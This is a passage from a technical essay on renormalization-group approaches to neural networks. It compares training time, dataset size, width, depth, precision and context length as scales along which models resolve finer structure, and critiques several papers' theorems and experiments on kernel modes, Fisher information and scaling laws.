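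The type of transition also determines how much warning a developer can expect. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that fluctuations grow as a system approaches a second-order transition, so developers may be able to detect a new capability before it has fully formed. Fluctuations need not grow before a first-order transition. Rubin and colleagues suggest looking instead for a few outlying neurons that have already aligned with an important direction.

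### The claim about the one-dimensional Ising model

Gong and Xia (2022) make a stronger claim in *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group*. They conclude that training a network on the one-dimensional Ising model is equivalent to renormalization. This Ising model is the chain of atoms in Mehta and Schwab's first example, where repeatedly removing every other atom drives the alignment strength J to zero. Gong and Xia define a corresponding strength Jₜ for the network's outputs at time t and prove that it also tends to zero.

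The theorem assumes that the best value of every weight is zero. The network's sigmoid neurons then output ½ for every input, so a perfectly trained network's output doesn't depend on the chain. The theorem also assumes simulated annealing, a training method that adds random noise on a carefully chosen schedule. It doesn't cover stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, because the proof needs a convergence result that Gong and Xia did not have for that method.

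The definition of Jₜ is a bigger problem. Gong and Xia require the sum that normalizes the chain's probabilities, Z(J), to equal a similar sum for the outputs multiplied by e^(N g(t)), where N is the number of atoms and g is a function they may choose. Once all M outputs equal ½, this condition becomes

Jₜ = (4/M) [log Z(J) − N log 2 − N g(t)].

They choose a g whose final value makes the bracket zero. If g stayed at zero instead, a long chain with J = 1 and as many outputs as atoms would give a final Jₜ of about 1.74, so the agreement with the fixed point comes from the choice of g.

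Even with their choice, the theorem compares only the endpoints. It doesn't show that any stage of training corresponds to removing every other atom. Training in the theorem also runs towards the coarse end, the opposite direction from the moving threshold and the Bayesian flow. So the result doesn't support the general claim that training is renormalization.

### Clocks, optimizers and starting points

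Outside the power-law example, schemes based on training time usually lack the rescaling step needed to determine which couplings are relevant. Howard and colleagues, in their ReLU experiment, reset the unimportant parameters but leave the others in their original units.

The number of training steps is also a poor measure of training time, because the threshold depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. For example, 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.1 train a fixed-kernel network about as far as 10,000 steps at 0.01. When the rate changes during training, the natural measure is the sum of the rates over all the steps so far.

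Measuring training time differently cannot correct for an optimizer that changes the order in which modes are learned. Newton's method, for example, in effect divides each mode's step by its eigenvalue, so all modes learn at the same speed and the threshold between learned and unlearned modes disappears. Adaptive optimizers can alter the order less drastically. Greenspan and colleagues accordingly describe the finest detail a trained network resolves as depending on its data, architecture and optimization procedure.

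Noise can also limit what a network learns. In the equilibrium theory that Rubin and colleagues use, a network with a fixed kernel learns a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of each mode on its training set, where λ is the mode's eigenvalue and σ² is now the strength of the noise. A mode whose eigenvalue is far below σ² stays almost entirely unlearned however long training lasts.

The data's singular values determine the order in which modes are learned only when the modes start at similar sizes. In the deep linear example, the mode of strength 0.5 would reach half its final strength before the mode of strength 1 if its initial response were more than about 500 times larger than the other's. Earlier training on another task could create such a difference.

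Some properties of the initial weights persist throughout training. Saxe and colleagues show that a² − b² stays constant. If s is 2, a network that starts with a² − b² = 3 ends with a = 2 and b = 1, while one that starts with a = b ends with both at about 1.41. The two networks compute the same function, but a ranking based on individual weights could give different results for them. They could also diverge if trained further on another task, because the first network's layers would learn at different speeds.

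## Dataset size: more data resolves finer structure

Training for longer cannot make up for missing data. Many different rules fit the same ten photographs of birds, and we can tell them apart only with more photographs. This limit applies to every optimizer, so dataset size may seem a more fundamental scale than training time.

Some researchers coarse-grain by discarding examples, which makes the inferred model vaguer. Others keep the dataset fixed and remove the patterns it is too small to determine, stopping when only learnable patterns remain.

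### Discarding data

Updating a model one example at a time resembles renormalization in reverse, so discarding examples should coarse-grain the model. In *The Inverse of Exact Renormalization Group Flows as Statistical Inference*, Berman and Klinger imagine the examples laid out along a line, where each point represents the model inferred from all the data to its left. Moving right adds examples and sharpens the predictions, and moving left does the reverse. The flow runs from the prior at the coarse end to the true source of the data at the fine end.

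The equation for discarding data resembles the one for heat spreading through metal, where sharp temperature differences disappear before broad ones. Berman and Klinger split a probability distribution into patterns that fade at different rates, and treat each pattern's rate as an energy. They argue that in a physical theory, this energy matches the ordinary one.

Fisher information determines which parameters the data can resolve. After T examples, the uncertainty in a parameter with Fisher information I is about 1/√(TI), provided that T is large and the parameters don't affect each other's estimates. Suppose one parameter has I = 100 and another has I = 0.01. With 10,000 examples, the uncertainties are 0.001 and 0.1. Determining the second parameter as precisely as the first would take 100 million examples.

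Parameters with high Fisher information are called stiff, and those with low Fisher information are called sloppy. Berman and colleagues treat stiff parameters as relevant and sloppy parameters as irrelevant. Discarding data adds the most uncertainty to the sloppy parameters. Adding the same noise to everything would also destroy information, they point out, but in no meaningful order.

The path of the flow depends on the order of the examples, because the best estimate shifts a little with each one. More seriously, Fisher information depends on the units of the parameters. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but it divides the Fisher information of each incoming weight by 100 and multiplies that of each outgoing weight by 100. This change alone can therefore move a weight from the relevant side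 of a cutoff to the irrelevant side. The scheme needs a rescaling rule to fix these units, but it doesn't include one.

### Pruning an autoencoder

Berman and colleagues tested the ranking on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Its first layer used 15,680 weights to compress images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to 20 numbers, and a second layer rebuilt the images. After training, they calculated the Fisher information of each first-layer weight and removed the weights that scored below a cutoff, which they raised in steps. For comparison, they removed the same number of weights either at random or smallest first.

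The autoencoder still worked well after losing more than half of the weights in that layer. The Fisher values averaged 0.71, with a large gap at about 0.1. Up to this gap, removing weights by Fisher information barely changed the error and did better than both alternatives. Soon after the gap, it produced a larger error than removing the smallest weights first.

Berman and colleagues expected this rise because the cutoff had begun to remove relevant weights. But if the Fisher information ranking were right among the relevant weights, it should have kept its lead. One likely reason it didn't is that setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by roughly ½Iw², so a large weight with modest Fisher information can matter more than a small weight with high Fisher information. The experiment therefore supports using Fisher information to find a group of dispensable weights, but not to rank the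 others.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of dataset size, because the number of training images never changed. A direct test would be to train the same network on fewer images and check whether the weights with low Fisher information become uncertain first.

### Unlearnable modes act as noise

Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, keep the dataset fixed and remove kernel modes instead. They consider infinitely wide networks in the lazy regime and average over random training sets with about n examples. Such a network learns a fraction

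λ / (λ + σ²/n)

of a mode with eigenvalue λ. The number σ² is the ridge parameter, the variance of the noise that the network assumes in its training labels. A larger ridge makes the network fit the examples less closely. The formula contains n because these eigenvalues describe the whole data distribution rather than one training set.

A mode far below the learnable threshold still varies randomly between networks, with variance λ. For the remaining modes, this variation has the same effect as extra label noise, so removing the mode raises the ridge from σ² to σ² + λ. After many removals, the effective ridge is σ² plus the sum of the removed eigenvalues. The derivation assumes that the modes behave like independent Gaussian variables across inputs and that each step removes much less variance than the current ridge. It is natural to stop at the first learnable mode, so the amount of data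 determines the coarse end of the flow.

How much this matters depends on the original noise. Suppose mode k has eigenvalue λ = 1/k² and there are 10,000 examples. If σ² is 1, the threshold is near mode 100. The eigenvalues beyond it add up to about 0.01, so removing those modes raises the ridge only from 1 to 1.01.

With no noise in the labels, all of the ridge comes from removed modes. The eigenvalues beyond mode k add up to about 1/k, so the threshold condition becomes 1/k² = (1/k)/n, which gives k = n. With 10,000 training examples, the network can then learn roughly 10,000 modes instead of 100. If the target follows the same power law as the eigenvalues, the error falls in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for a fixed ridge. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues derive this only heuristically, at the edge of where their approximation should hold, but the result agrees with an exponent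 that earlier researchers found by another method.

When the modes are not independent, the effective ridge varies from input to input. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues tested this with a kernel with only two modes, x and x² − 1, and a target of x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x. The target is uncorrelated with both modes, so the standard theory predicts an average output of zero. But removing the mode x² − 1 adds more noise at some inputs than at others, and under this uneven weighting the target is correlated with x. The renormalized theory therefore predicts a small slope. In simulations with 100 examples per training set, the average output was almost zero when the second mode had an eigenvalue of zero. When the eigenvalue was 0.1, the output followed the predicted slope, which was less than 0.03.

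This scheme connects renormalization to a network's error on new data more directly than the Bayesian one. According to Howard, Jefferson and colleagues, work on Bayesian flows had not yet predicted analytically how well networks generalize. But they also leave out rescaling in their scheme, so although they can calculate how the ridge changes, they cannot classify other terms as relevant or irrelevant.

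### The learnability threshold

Peraza Coppola and colleagues add the missing rescaling step. They describe a trained, infinitely wide network by the probability of its outputs, averaged over training sets with P examples. If fₖ is the network's response in mode k and yₖ is the target, this probability is proportional to e^S, where

S = −½ Σₖ fₖ²/λₖ − (P/2κ) Σₖ (fₖ − yₖ)².

Physicists call S the action. The first term favours small responses, especially in modes with small eigenvalues. The second pulls each response towards its target, more strongly when there are more examples or when the ridge, here written κ, is smaller. Setting the derivative of S with respect to fₖ to zero gives the most probable response:

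fₖ = yₖ λₖ / (λₖ + κ/P).

The network learns half of a mode when λₖ = κ/P. For eigenvalues λₖ = k^(−1−α), the half-learned mode has the number

k = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)).

The table shows how much of each mode the network learns when α = 1 and κ = 1:

| Mode number | Learned with 10,000 examples | Learned with 40,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 80% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 80% |
| 200 | 20% | 50% |
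| 1,000 | 1% | 4% |

Quadrupling the data moves the whole profile to mode numbers twice as high. The threshold is even more gradual than the one for training time. For a network to learn 95% of one mode and 5% of another, their eigenvalues must differ by a factor of 361, compared with 58 for training time in the lazy regime.

As in lazy training, the modes don't interact here, so all the change comes from renumbering. Suppose the description starts with 1,000 modes and 10,000 examples. Removing the upper half of the modes and doubling the remaining mode numbers restores the cutoff to 1,000 and moves the half-learned mode from 100 to 200. The coefficient P/κ must therefore grow from 10,000 to 40,000, so it is a relevant coupling. Once the number of modes has shrunk by a factor of 10, the half-learned mode reaches the cutoff and the flow stops. With 40,000 examples, the flow would stop after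 a factor of 5.

### A correction that couples the modes

Finite width, or a loss function other than the squared error, adds further terms to the action. Peraza Coppola and colleagues study the term

−PU [Σₖ (fₖ − yₖ)²]²,

where U sets its strength. The bracket contains the total squared error, so an error in one mode changes how strongly the data correct all the others. Differentiating the action shows that, if E is the total squared error, the term has roughly the effect of replacing 1/κ with 1/κ + 4UE. For example, with κ = 4, U = 0.05 and E = 0.5, the effective ridge falls to about 2.9. Errors in fine modes that the network cannot learn thus make it fit the coarse modes more closely.

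Howard, Jefferson and colleagues found the opposite effect, in which unlearnable modes raise the ridge. The results differ because the interaction in their work arises from random variation between training sets, which weakens the data's influence, whereas a positive U adds a penalty on large errors. So we can't say in general whether discarded detail helps or hinders learning coarse structure.

In most physical theories, each interaction has one scaling dimension, an exponent that describes how the interaction grows under coarse-graining. An exponent of 3 means that halving the number of modes multiplies the interaction by 2³ = 8. The term above has no single exponent because it pairs the error in each mode with itself. To renumber the discrete list of modes, Peraza Coppola and colleagues replace it with a continuous one and spread each pair over a window one mode wide. Doubling the mode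 numbers also doubles the width of this window.

The effect of the wider window depends on whether the removed modes contribute average errors or random fluctuations. Average errors change smoothly from one mode to the next, so a window twice as wide contributes twice as much. Random fluctuations in different modes are independent, so each fluctuation pairs only with itself and the width of the window makes no difference. Calculations therefore lose a factor of 2 for each such pairing.

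Peraza Coppola and colleagues accordingly give the interaction a scaling interval, a range of exponents from γ − 1 to γ. They focus on targets with yₖ² proportional to k^(−2−α), where γ = 2(1 + α). If α is 1, the interval runs from 3 to 4, so each halving multiplies the effect of the interaction by between 8 and 16. The interaction is relevant because the whole interval is positive. If the interval included zero, the interaction could not be clearly classified as relevant or irrelevant. Some interactions with more factors have wider intervals, and those that never pair a mode with itself have a single exponent.

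Because the window widens, the flow also depends on how much coarse-graining has already taken place, not only on the current couplings. The standard physical theory with a fourth-power interaction can have a second fixed point, where the interaction stays finite, but this flow has no such point in the usual sense.

### Why more data makes networks alike

Peraza Coppola and colleagues find that an interaction in this theory can be irrelevant at the coarse end only if it contains inverse powers of the eigenvalues, which give extra weight to the fine modes. All simpler interactions grow. In a magnet, most microscopic details fade and leave a handful of relevant couplings, but the same procedure would not produce such a short list here.

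Universality in this theory appears as the dataset grows. More examples stop the flow earlier, so the interaction grows less before it affects the learnable modes. When α is 1, increasing the dataset from 10,000 to 40,000 examples reduces the interaction's effect at the stopping point to between a quarter and a half of what it was. Two networks with different values of U therefore become more alike as P increases, and both approach the infinitely wide network. The strong nuclear force has a similar property, called asymptotic freedom, in which the interaction weakens at high energies.

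The simple fixed point becomes unstable if yₖ² falls more slowly than 1/k, so that much of the target lies in fine modes. The argument also applies to increasing P with the original U held fixed. Developers often increase network size and data together, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues note that careful analysis of that case shows marked departures from the simple limit.

### Simulations and learning curves

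To test the theory, Peraza Coppola and colleagues simulated training with random noise for 50 million small steps, using α = 0.2, U = 0.05 and a target with yₖ² proportional to k^(−1.3). They compared the average error in each mode with three predictions. The renormalized theory was more accurate than both a theory without the interaction and one that included it only as a first-order correction. Its largest errors were in modes near the learnability threshold, where random fluctuations matter most.

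In a second test, Peraza Coppola and colleagues checked whether a network could do as well with half the data. The original system had 1,000 examples and a ridge of 3.98, so the half-learned mode is near 100 if the interaction is ignored. With 500 examples and the same settings, the half-learned mode drops to about 56 and the errors are larger. They then used the flow equations to find new values of κ and U for the smaller dataset. With these values, the average errors in the first 500 modes matched those of the original system.

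Most of this transfer occurs because halving κ along with P keeps P/κ, and therefore the threshold, the same. The interaction lowers the required ridge somewhat further. The network therefore fits each of its fewer examples more closely. This could easily lead to overfitting, which the theory cannot capture because its underlying approximation gives the same error on training data and new data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues acknowledge that the result relies heavily on strong regularization (a large ridge), and leave transfer between networks of different widths to future work.

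They also calculated learning curves, which show how the error falls as the dataset size P grows. Without the interaction, the error has one part that shrinks as P^(−0.25) and another, due to random variation between networks, that shrinks as P^(−0.17). The corrections from the interaction shrink faster, with exponents between −0.33 and −0.5, so the curves with and without the interaction slowly converge. The ratio of the slowest correction to the slowest main term falls as P^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data. A real dataset may never be large enough for the universal behaviour to dominate.

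Peraza Coppola and colleagues compared their learning-curve formula with numerical solutions of their own flow equations, not with trained networks, and the two agreed from about a million examples onwards. The mode-by-mode simulations are better evidence for the theory, although they too use an idealized target and a weak interaction. It isn't yet known whether language models or image classifiers follow the corrected curves.

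### Choosing between two solutions

In the kernel theory, more data gradually brings finer modes within reach. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes cases where more data makes a model switch from one solution to a quite different one. For a Bayesian learner with n independent examples, the free energy of a solution is approximately

F = nL + c log n,

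where L is the loss per example, c is a complexity coefficient and log is the natural logarithm. The probability of the solution, including all the nearby parameter settings that perform almost as well, is proportional to e^(−F), so the solution with the lower free energy is more probable.

The second term follows from the uncertainty formula. If the data determine each of a solution's d parameters to within about 1/√n, the share of all parameter settings that perform almost as well as the solution shrinks as n^(−d/2). The negative logarithm of this share is (d/2) log n, so c is d/2.

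Neural networks usually have a smaller c than this, because many changes to their weights have little or no effect on the output. If the loss rises as the fourth power of a parameter's distance from its best value, the data determine that parameter only to within about n^(−1/4), and it adds ¼ to c instead of ½. Halving the uncertainty in the parameter then takes 16 times as much data instead of four times as much.

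The Fisher information of w is exactly zero at its best value, so a cutoff in the ranking by Fisher information would discard w however much data there was. But the data do eventually determine w, though more slowly. The ranking misses this because Fisher information measures sensitivity to very small changes and can miss the effect of larger ones.

Now compare a simple solution with a complex one whose loss is lower by 0.001 per example but whose complexity coefficient is higher by 5. The complex solution gains 0.001n from its better fit and pays 5 log n for its complexity. The two are equal when n is about 54,500:

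| Examples | Gain from better fit | Cost of complexity | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 46.1 | Simple, overwhelmingly |
| 50,000 | 50 | 54.1 | Simple, by about 60 to 1 |
| 54,500 | 54.5 | 54.5 | Neither |
| 60,000 | 60 | 55.0 | Complex, by about 150 to 1 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 57.6 | Complex, overwhelmingly |

With enough examples, an advantage in loss far too small to notice in any one example determines which solution is preferred, and the preference reverses over a fairly narrow range of dataset sizes. If the two solutions had exactly the same loss, as two objectives that fit the training data equally well would, more data of the same kind would only strengthen the preference for the simpler one.

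### Objections to counting examples

The crossover supports the view of Greenspan, Dmitry Vaintrob and colleagues that dataset size is a control parameter rather than a scale. Increasing n past 54,500 selects a different solution, but the formula does not imply that the simple solution is a coarse-grained version of the complex one. For example, the simple solution might be a rule of thumb and the complex one an exact algorithm that shares no parts with it. Removing detail from the algorithm would then not produce the rule of thumb.

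Even where more data adds detail smoothly, the number of examples may be the wrong quantity to track. In the action of Peraza Coppola and colleagues, P appears in the learnability threshold only through the ratio P/κ, so 10,000 examples with a ridge of 1 resolve the same modes as 20,000 with a ridge of 2. Singular learning theory has a similar ambiguity because researchers often multiply the loss by an adjustable factor, and halving it moves the crossover from about 54,500 examples to about 109,000. These trade-offs suggest that precision, meaning how small a difference in loss counts, may be a more natural scale than the number of examples.

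The formulas also assume that the examples are independent draws from one source. Copying every photograph doubles the count without adding any information. Neighbouring sentences in a document overlap in content, so a model learns less about English from a million words of one novel than from a million words by a thousand authors. Changing the mixture of data can also change the kernel's modes and eigenvalues, because they depend on the data distribution. If medical scans are added to a collection of bird photographs, the old and new datasets no longer share a single list of modes along which the threshold could move.

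The free energy determines which solution is more probable for an ideal Bayesian learner, but ordinary training may not find that solution. A network that settles on the simple solution early in training can stay there even with 100,000 examples, if every path to the complex solution passes through weights with a higher loss. The optimizer and the starting weights then determine how much the network learns of the structure that this many examples could resolve.

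## Where the four axes agree and where they part

Training time, data and width can agree closely in a network with a fixed kernel whose eigenvalues fall as 1/k². Training for a time of 10,000, in units of one over the learning rate, puts the threshold at 1/10,000, the eigenvalue of mode 100. A dataset of 10,000 examples with a ridge of 1 gives the same threshold. A limited width can also stop the network near mode 100, because a network cannot represent more independent patterns than it has features.

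### One cutoff, moved in three ways

*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) represents width by the number N of random mixtures of the kernel's modes from which the network builds its output. The network trains only the weight on each mixture. The paper's equations imply that, with unlimited data and training time, the network learns a fraction λ/(λ + ν) of a mode with eigenvalue λ, where ν is set so that these fractions add up to N. For the 1/k² spectrum, a network with 157 mixtures learns half of mode 100.

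The table shows how much of each mode the network learns when only one resource is limited:

| Mode number | Training time of 10,000 | 10,000 examples, ridge 1 | 157 random mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 22% | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Each of the three resources therefore moves a cutoff along the same internal ordering, the list of eigenvalues. When the cutoffs differ, the lowest one limits what the network learns. With 157 mixtures, for example, even unlimited training leaves half of mode 100 unlearned.

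The resources differ in how fast they move the cutoff. Moving it from mode 100 to mode 200 takes four times as much training or, at a fixed ridge, four times as many examples. It takes only twice as many mixtures or, without a ridge, twice as many examples.

### Why depth does not fit

Adding layers to a lazy network changes its kernel. If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, for example, the modes are waves at any depth, but their eigenvalues differ between a network with 10 layers and one with 20. Depth alone doesn't set a cutoff on either network's list of eigenvalues.

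Depth can act as a cutoff on another list. In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) study a simplified transformer that learns from its prompt. Each prompt contains example inputs and outputs that follow a new linear rule, and the network has to predict the output for another input without changing its weights. Each layer in effect performs one step of gradient descent on those examples.

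Suppose the examples in the prompt vary strongly in one direction, with eigenvalue 1, and weakly in another, with eigenvalue 0.1. If every layer takes a step of size 1, the first layer removes all the error in the strong direction but only a tenth of the error in the weak one. After 10 layers, 35% of the weak direction's error remains, and after 50 layers, 0.5%. Depth here resembles training time, but it reduces error along the modes of the prompt instead of those of the training set.

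Extra layers may also bring no benefit. If all prompts share the same strong and weak directions, training can store a correction for them in the weights, and one layer is enough for very long prompts, though the resulting network does worse when the directions change. If the directions vary from prompt to prompt during training, depth helps at any prompt length, and the error has separate power-law terms for training time, width, depth and prompt length.

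### Different exponents from the same ordering

Scaling laws describe how a network's error falls as a power of its resources. In the fixed-kernel model of Bordelon and colleagues, the remaining error is roughly the part of the target beyond the cutoff. If this part halves whenever the cutoff doubles, then with the 1/k² spectrum the error is proportional to 1/N for a network with N mixtures, but only to 1/√t for a training time t.

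Training compute is proportional to N × t. With eight times as much compute, the best choice is to train four times as long with twice as many mixtures, which moves both cutoffs from 100 to 200. So the exponents differ even though increasing either training time or model size adds modes in the same order.

This agreement holds late in training. Early in training, a limited width doesn't hide the fine modes but changes the error by an amount proportional to 1/N on any task. The model also explains why averaging the outputs of many small networks is a poor substitute for a larger one. Averaging removes the random differences between them, but it can't restore modes that all of them miss.

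Bordelon and colleagues then trained residual networks to distinguish living things from objects in images from CIFAR-5M, a large dataset. The kernel's eigenvalues fell roughly as 1/k², as in the example above, but the unexplained part of the task shrank only as k^(−0.15). The theory predicts that the error should fall as C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, so halving the error would take about a million times as much computation. Networks restricted to their initial kernels followed this prediction closely. Ordinary networks, which could learn features, improved much faster, and their kernels kept changing throughout training.

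### When the kernel changes

In a follow-up, *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) let the kernel adapt. They write the eigenvalues as k^(−α) and the part of the target beyond mode k as k^(−αβ), so when β is small, much of the target lies in fine modes. For β above 1, feature learning leaves the exponents unchanged. For β below 1, which they consider more typical of real data, the exponent for training time rises from β to 2β/(1 + β), while the exponent for model size stays at αβ.

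The running example has α = 2 and β = ½, so the time exponent rises from ½ to ⅔. Ignoring constant factors, a training time of 10,000 reaches about mode 460 instead of mode 100, while the width cutoff stays the same. Doubling the time cutoff takes 2.8 times as much training time instead of four times.

Learning accelerates because the kernel grows during training. In the approximate solution, this growth multiplies every eigenvalue by the same factor, so the network learns the modes faster but in the same order. Time and width therefore still order the modes the same way, but a given width now corresponds to a different training time.

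The predicted exponents fitted four-layer networks that learned functions on a circle and image networks trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M, networks with strong feature learning improved at the predicted rate at first, then faster. One possible reason is that the model behind the prediction can only reweight and mix the features it starts with.

Feature learning can also change the order itself. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, estimate how many examples a network needs before a feature emerges. They start from the probability that a random network resembles the target. The lower this probability, the more data training needs to single out such a network. At a fixed ridge, the number of examples is roughly proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability. They then compare several ways a network could come to resemble the target,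 and predict that the one needing the fewest examples will occur.

Their main example has d inputs, two hidden layers with N₁ and N₂ neurons, and a target that is a cubic function of one hidden direction in the input. Suppose M neurons in the second layer align with this direction. Aligning them costs about Md examples, and building the cubic function from so few neurons costs about N₂/M more. The total is smallest when M = √(N₂/d), where it is proportional to √(N₂d). The table compares this with two alternatives, leaving out constant factors:

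| What the network does | Examples needed | d = N₁ = N₂ = 100 | Same, but N₁ = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its kernel fixed | d³ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Aligns some second-layer neurons with the direction | √(N₂d) | 100 | 100 |
| Aligns some first-layer neurons, and the second layer builds the cubic | (N₁N₂d)^(1/3) | 100 | 200 |

The first layer's width therefore affects where the feature forms. In experiments, the number of aligned neurons in the first layer grew with its width, as predicted, until second-layer neurons began to align instead. Width acts as a control parameter here because changing it changes the mechanism rather than moving a cutoff.

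The initial kernel's ranking of patterns is also a poor guide to what this network can learn, because it treats all cubic patterns in the inputs as equally difficult. But the argument is heuristic, describes networks trained to equilibrium, and doesn't yet cover several interacting features.

### A rival account for language models

The kernel theories trace scaling laws to power laws in the data. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that three unrelated mechanisms fix the exponents of large language models, largely regardless of the data's details:

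- The error due to limited training falls as t^(−1/3). The softmax function, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities, produces ever smaller gradients as the predictions sharpen.
- The error due to limited width falls as 1/width. A language model stores more features than it has dimensions, so they interfere with one another.
- The error due to limited depth falls as 1/depth. Successive layers make similar small corrections, and their errors partly average out.

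If this is right, the three resources remove different kinds of error, and no single list of modes can replace them. Dataset size would hardly count as a separate axis, because language models usually see each piece of text about once, so the amount of data grows with training time.

Liu and Gore's formulas fit published results for three families of language models. For one, Chinchilla, two earlier analyses that left the data exponent free found 0.28 and 0.37, on either side of ⅓. Liu and Gore call their hypothesis plausible and say it needs more verification.

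The two accounts may apply to different networks, because the kernel theories assume a squared-error loss and Liu and Gore's time exponent depends on softmax. In the experiments on the circle, changing the target's spectrum changed the exponent, as the kernel theory predicts. Changing the spectrum of a language model's training text would be a good test, because Liu and Gore expect only the coefficients to change.

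### Orderings inside the network

If time, data and width only move a cutoff, a renormalization scheme still needs an ordering to cut. Kernel eigenvalues order patterns by how easily the network learns them, which is a poor measure of importance, as the waterbirds example showed. They may also provide no natural place to cut. The blog post *Fruit of Preterition* proposes turning the kernel into a random walk between examples or between weights, and grouping those among which the walk stays for a long time. A gap in the walk's eigenvalues would then determine the number of groups, but a smooth power law may have no such gap. In the 1/k² example, the eigenvalue of mode 100 is only 2% larger than that of mode 101.

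Dmitry Vaintrob, a co-author of the 2026 agenda, suggests using precision as the scale, meaning how much error an explanation of the network is allowed to have. To lower the precision, he would add random noise to the trained weights while gradient steps keep the loss near a chosen, higher level. The strength of the noise acts as a temperature. The noise should first destroy the circuits (parts of the network that do a particular job) that reduce the loss least relative to their complexity.

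Suppose a network's rule for regular French verbs prevents 9,000 errors and takes 100 units of description, while its memory of one irregular verb prevents 50 errors and takes 10 units. The rule prevents 90 errors per unit and the exception prevents 5, so a moderate temperature removes the exception and keeps the rule. Peraza Coppola and colleagues point out that the ridge in the fixed-kernel example corresponds to the temperature of the training noise. Raising the ridge from 1 to 4 moves the half-learned mode from the 100th to the 50th.

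Training time can reverse this ordering. In a network that groks, going back to an earlier checkpoint removes the general rule, but raising the temperature should remove the memorized answers first.

Precision also has practical limits. Memorizing one of n examples improves average accuracy by about 1/n, so a circuit of the same complexity that improves accuracy by less than this is hard to distinguish from memorization. Two random samples at the same temperature may damage different circuits. Vaintrob expects most circuits to fade gradually over overlapping ranges, because networks probably lack the wide gaps between energy scales that physicists rely on.

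Input resolution orders patterns by their size in an image or text, so blurring a photograph removes fine texture first. But size doesn't determine importance, since a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a contract. Greenspan and colleagues also warn that the hierarchy a language model learns from text need not match the order of its kernel modes.

Another proposed scale is context length, the amount of text a model can use at once, but it works differently from resolution. Cutting a model's context from 10,000 words to 100 leaves nearby words intact but removes long-range structure, such as a definition on the first page. Context length therefore limits the largest scale available, as the size of a magnet does. Coarse-graining a text would instead require merging neighbouring words into phrases, and phrases into larger units.

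Context length can also act as a control parameter. For a single layer of attention learning a cubic target, Rubin and colleagues predict that the number of examples needed grows as the square root of the context length, so a context four times as long needs twice as many examples. Their simulations match this scaling.

The noise level in a diffusion model orders patterns by how much they vary across the data. If a pattern has variance v and the noise has variance s², the best linear estimate recovers a fraction v/(v + s²) of the pattern. This is the learnability formula with the noise variance in place of the ridge. If the kth pattern has variance 1/k², the 100th pattern is half recovered when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. Doubling that standard deviation moves the half-recovered point to the 50th pattern.

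However, these patterns are in the data, and we can't tell from the noise level which parts of the network represent them. Faint patterns also disappear early even when they matter, as a hairline fracture in an X-ray might. Greenspan and colleagues add that a diffusion model learns to transform individual samples, whereas a physical flow describes how a whole ensemble changes with scale.

### Hyperparameter transfer

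Developers often tune settings such as the learning rate on a small network and reuse them on a large one. Renormalization suggests when this should work. For example, one fixed-kernel system might have a training time of 10,000, with 10,000 examples and 157 mixtures, and another a training time of 40,000, with 40,000 examples and 314 mixtures. Removing the upper half of the first system's modes and doubling the remaining mode numbers gives the learning profile of the second, so the two systems lie on the same trajectory. A system with 40,000 examples but only 157 mixtures does not lie on it, because its width keeps the cutoff near mode 100.

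Peraza Coppola and colleagues tested this idea by changing the amount of data, and they outline how it could extend to width and depth. A theorist would calculate how a larger network changes the flow of the other settings, such as the ridge and the learning rate, and then choose new values that keep the coarse description unchanged. The best settings for a small dataset should then remain the best for a large one, if the exponent of the learning curve doesn't depend on them.

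Settings tuned on a small network may not transfer to a larger one that works by a different mechanism. In the cubic example, widening only the first layer can move the feature from the first layer to the second. Renumbering the modes cannot correct for such a change in mechanism.

### Flows along several scales

A network may need a flow along several scales at once. Greenspan and colleagues see how to relate or combine the candidate scales as a core problem for their programme. Physics encourages them, because schemes that define scale quite differently there often lead to the same coarse theory.

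With more than one axis, whether a quantity is relevant depends on the direction of the flow. In a plain random ReLU network, for example, the signal's departure from a bell curve is proportional to depth divided by width, so it grows with depth and shrinks with width. Doubling both leaves it unchanged.

Researchers disagree about how width and depth should grow together. Liu and Gore expect the best width to stay proportional to depth, at about 64 times the number of layers for the Chinchilla models, although any ratio between 20 and 180 works nearly as well. In the in-context model of Bordelon and colleagues, the best depth grows as a power of the width, with an exponent that depends on the data.

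Two orderings together can also isolate a circuit that neither could alone. Vaintrob suggests combining a higher temperature, which removes inefficient circuits, with a smaller network or an earlier checkpoint, which lacks the circuits that need more capacity or training. This would leave only a band of behaviour between the two limits.

*Fruit of Preterition* proposes coarse-graining the data and the weights together. Some weights may belong to one circuit when a network processes a handwritten 3 and to another when it processes an 8, so averaging over all digits would mix the two circuits. The proposed method sorts the inputs into clusters, then looks for groups of weights within each cluster. Varying the number of clusters would show how the circuits split and merge as the data is described more finely or coarsely. If averaging causes the mixing, the groups of weights should be more distinct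 within a cluster than across the whole dataset.

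## Placing a learned objective on each axis

To place a learned objective on a scale axis, a researcher must first express it as a number that can grow or shrink under coarse-graining. No published renormalization calculation appears to have done this for a trained agent, and the guarantee Greenspan and colleagues propose about discarded features is still a goal for future work. Small examples can still show what would determine whether the number grows or shrinks.

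### An objective as a coordinate

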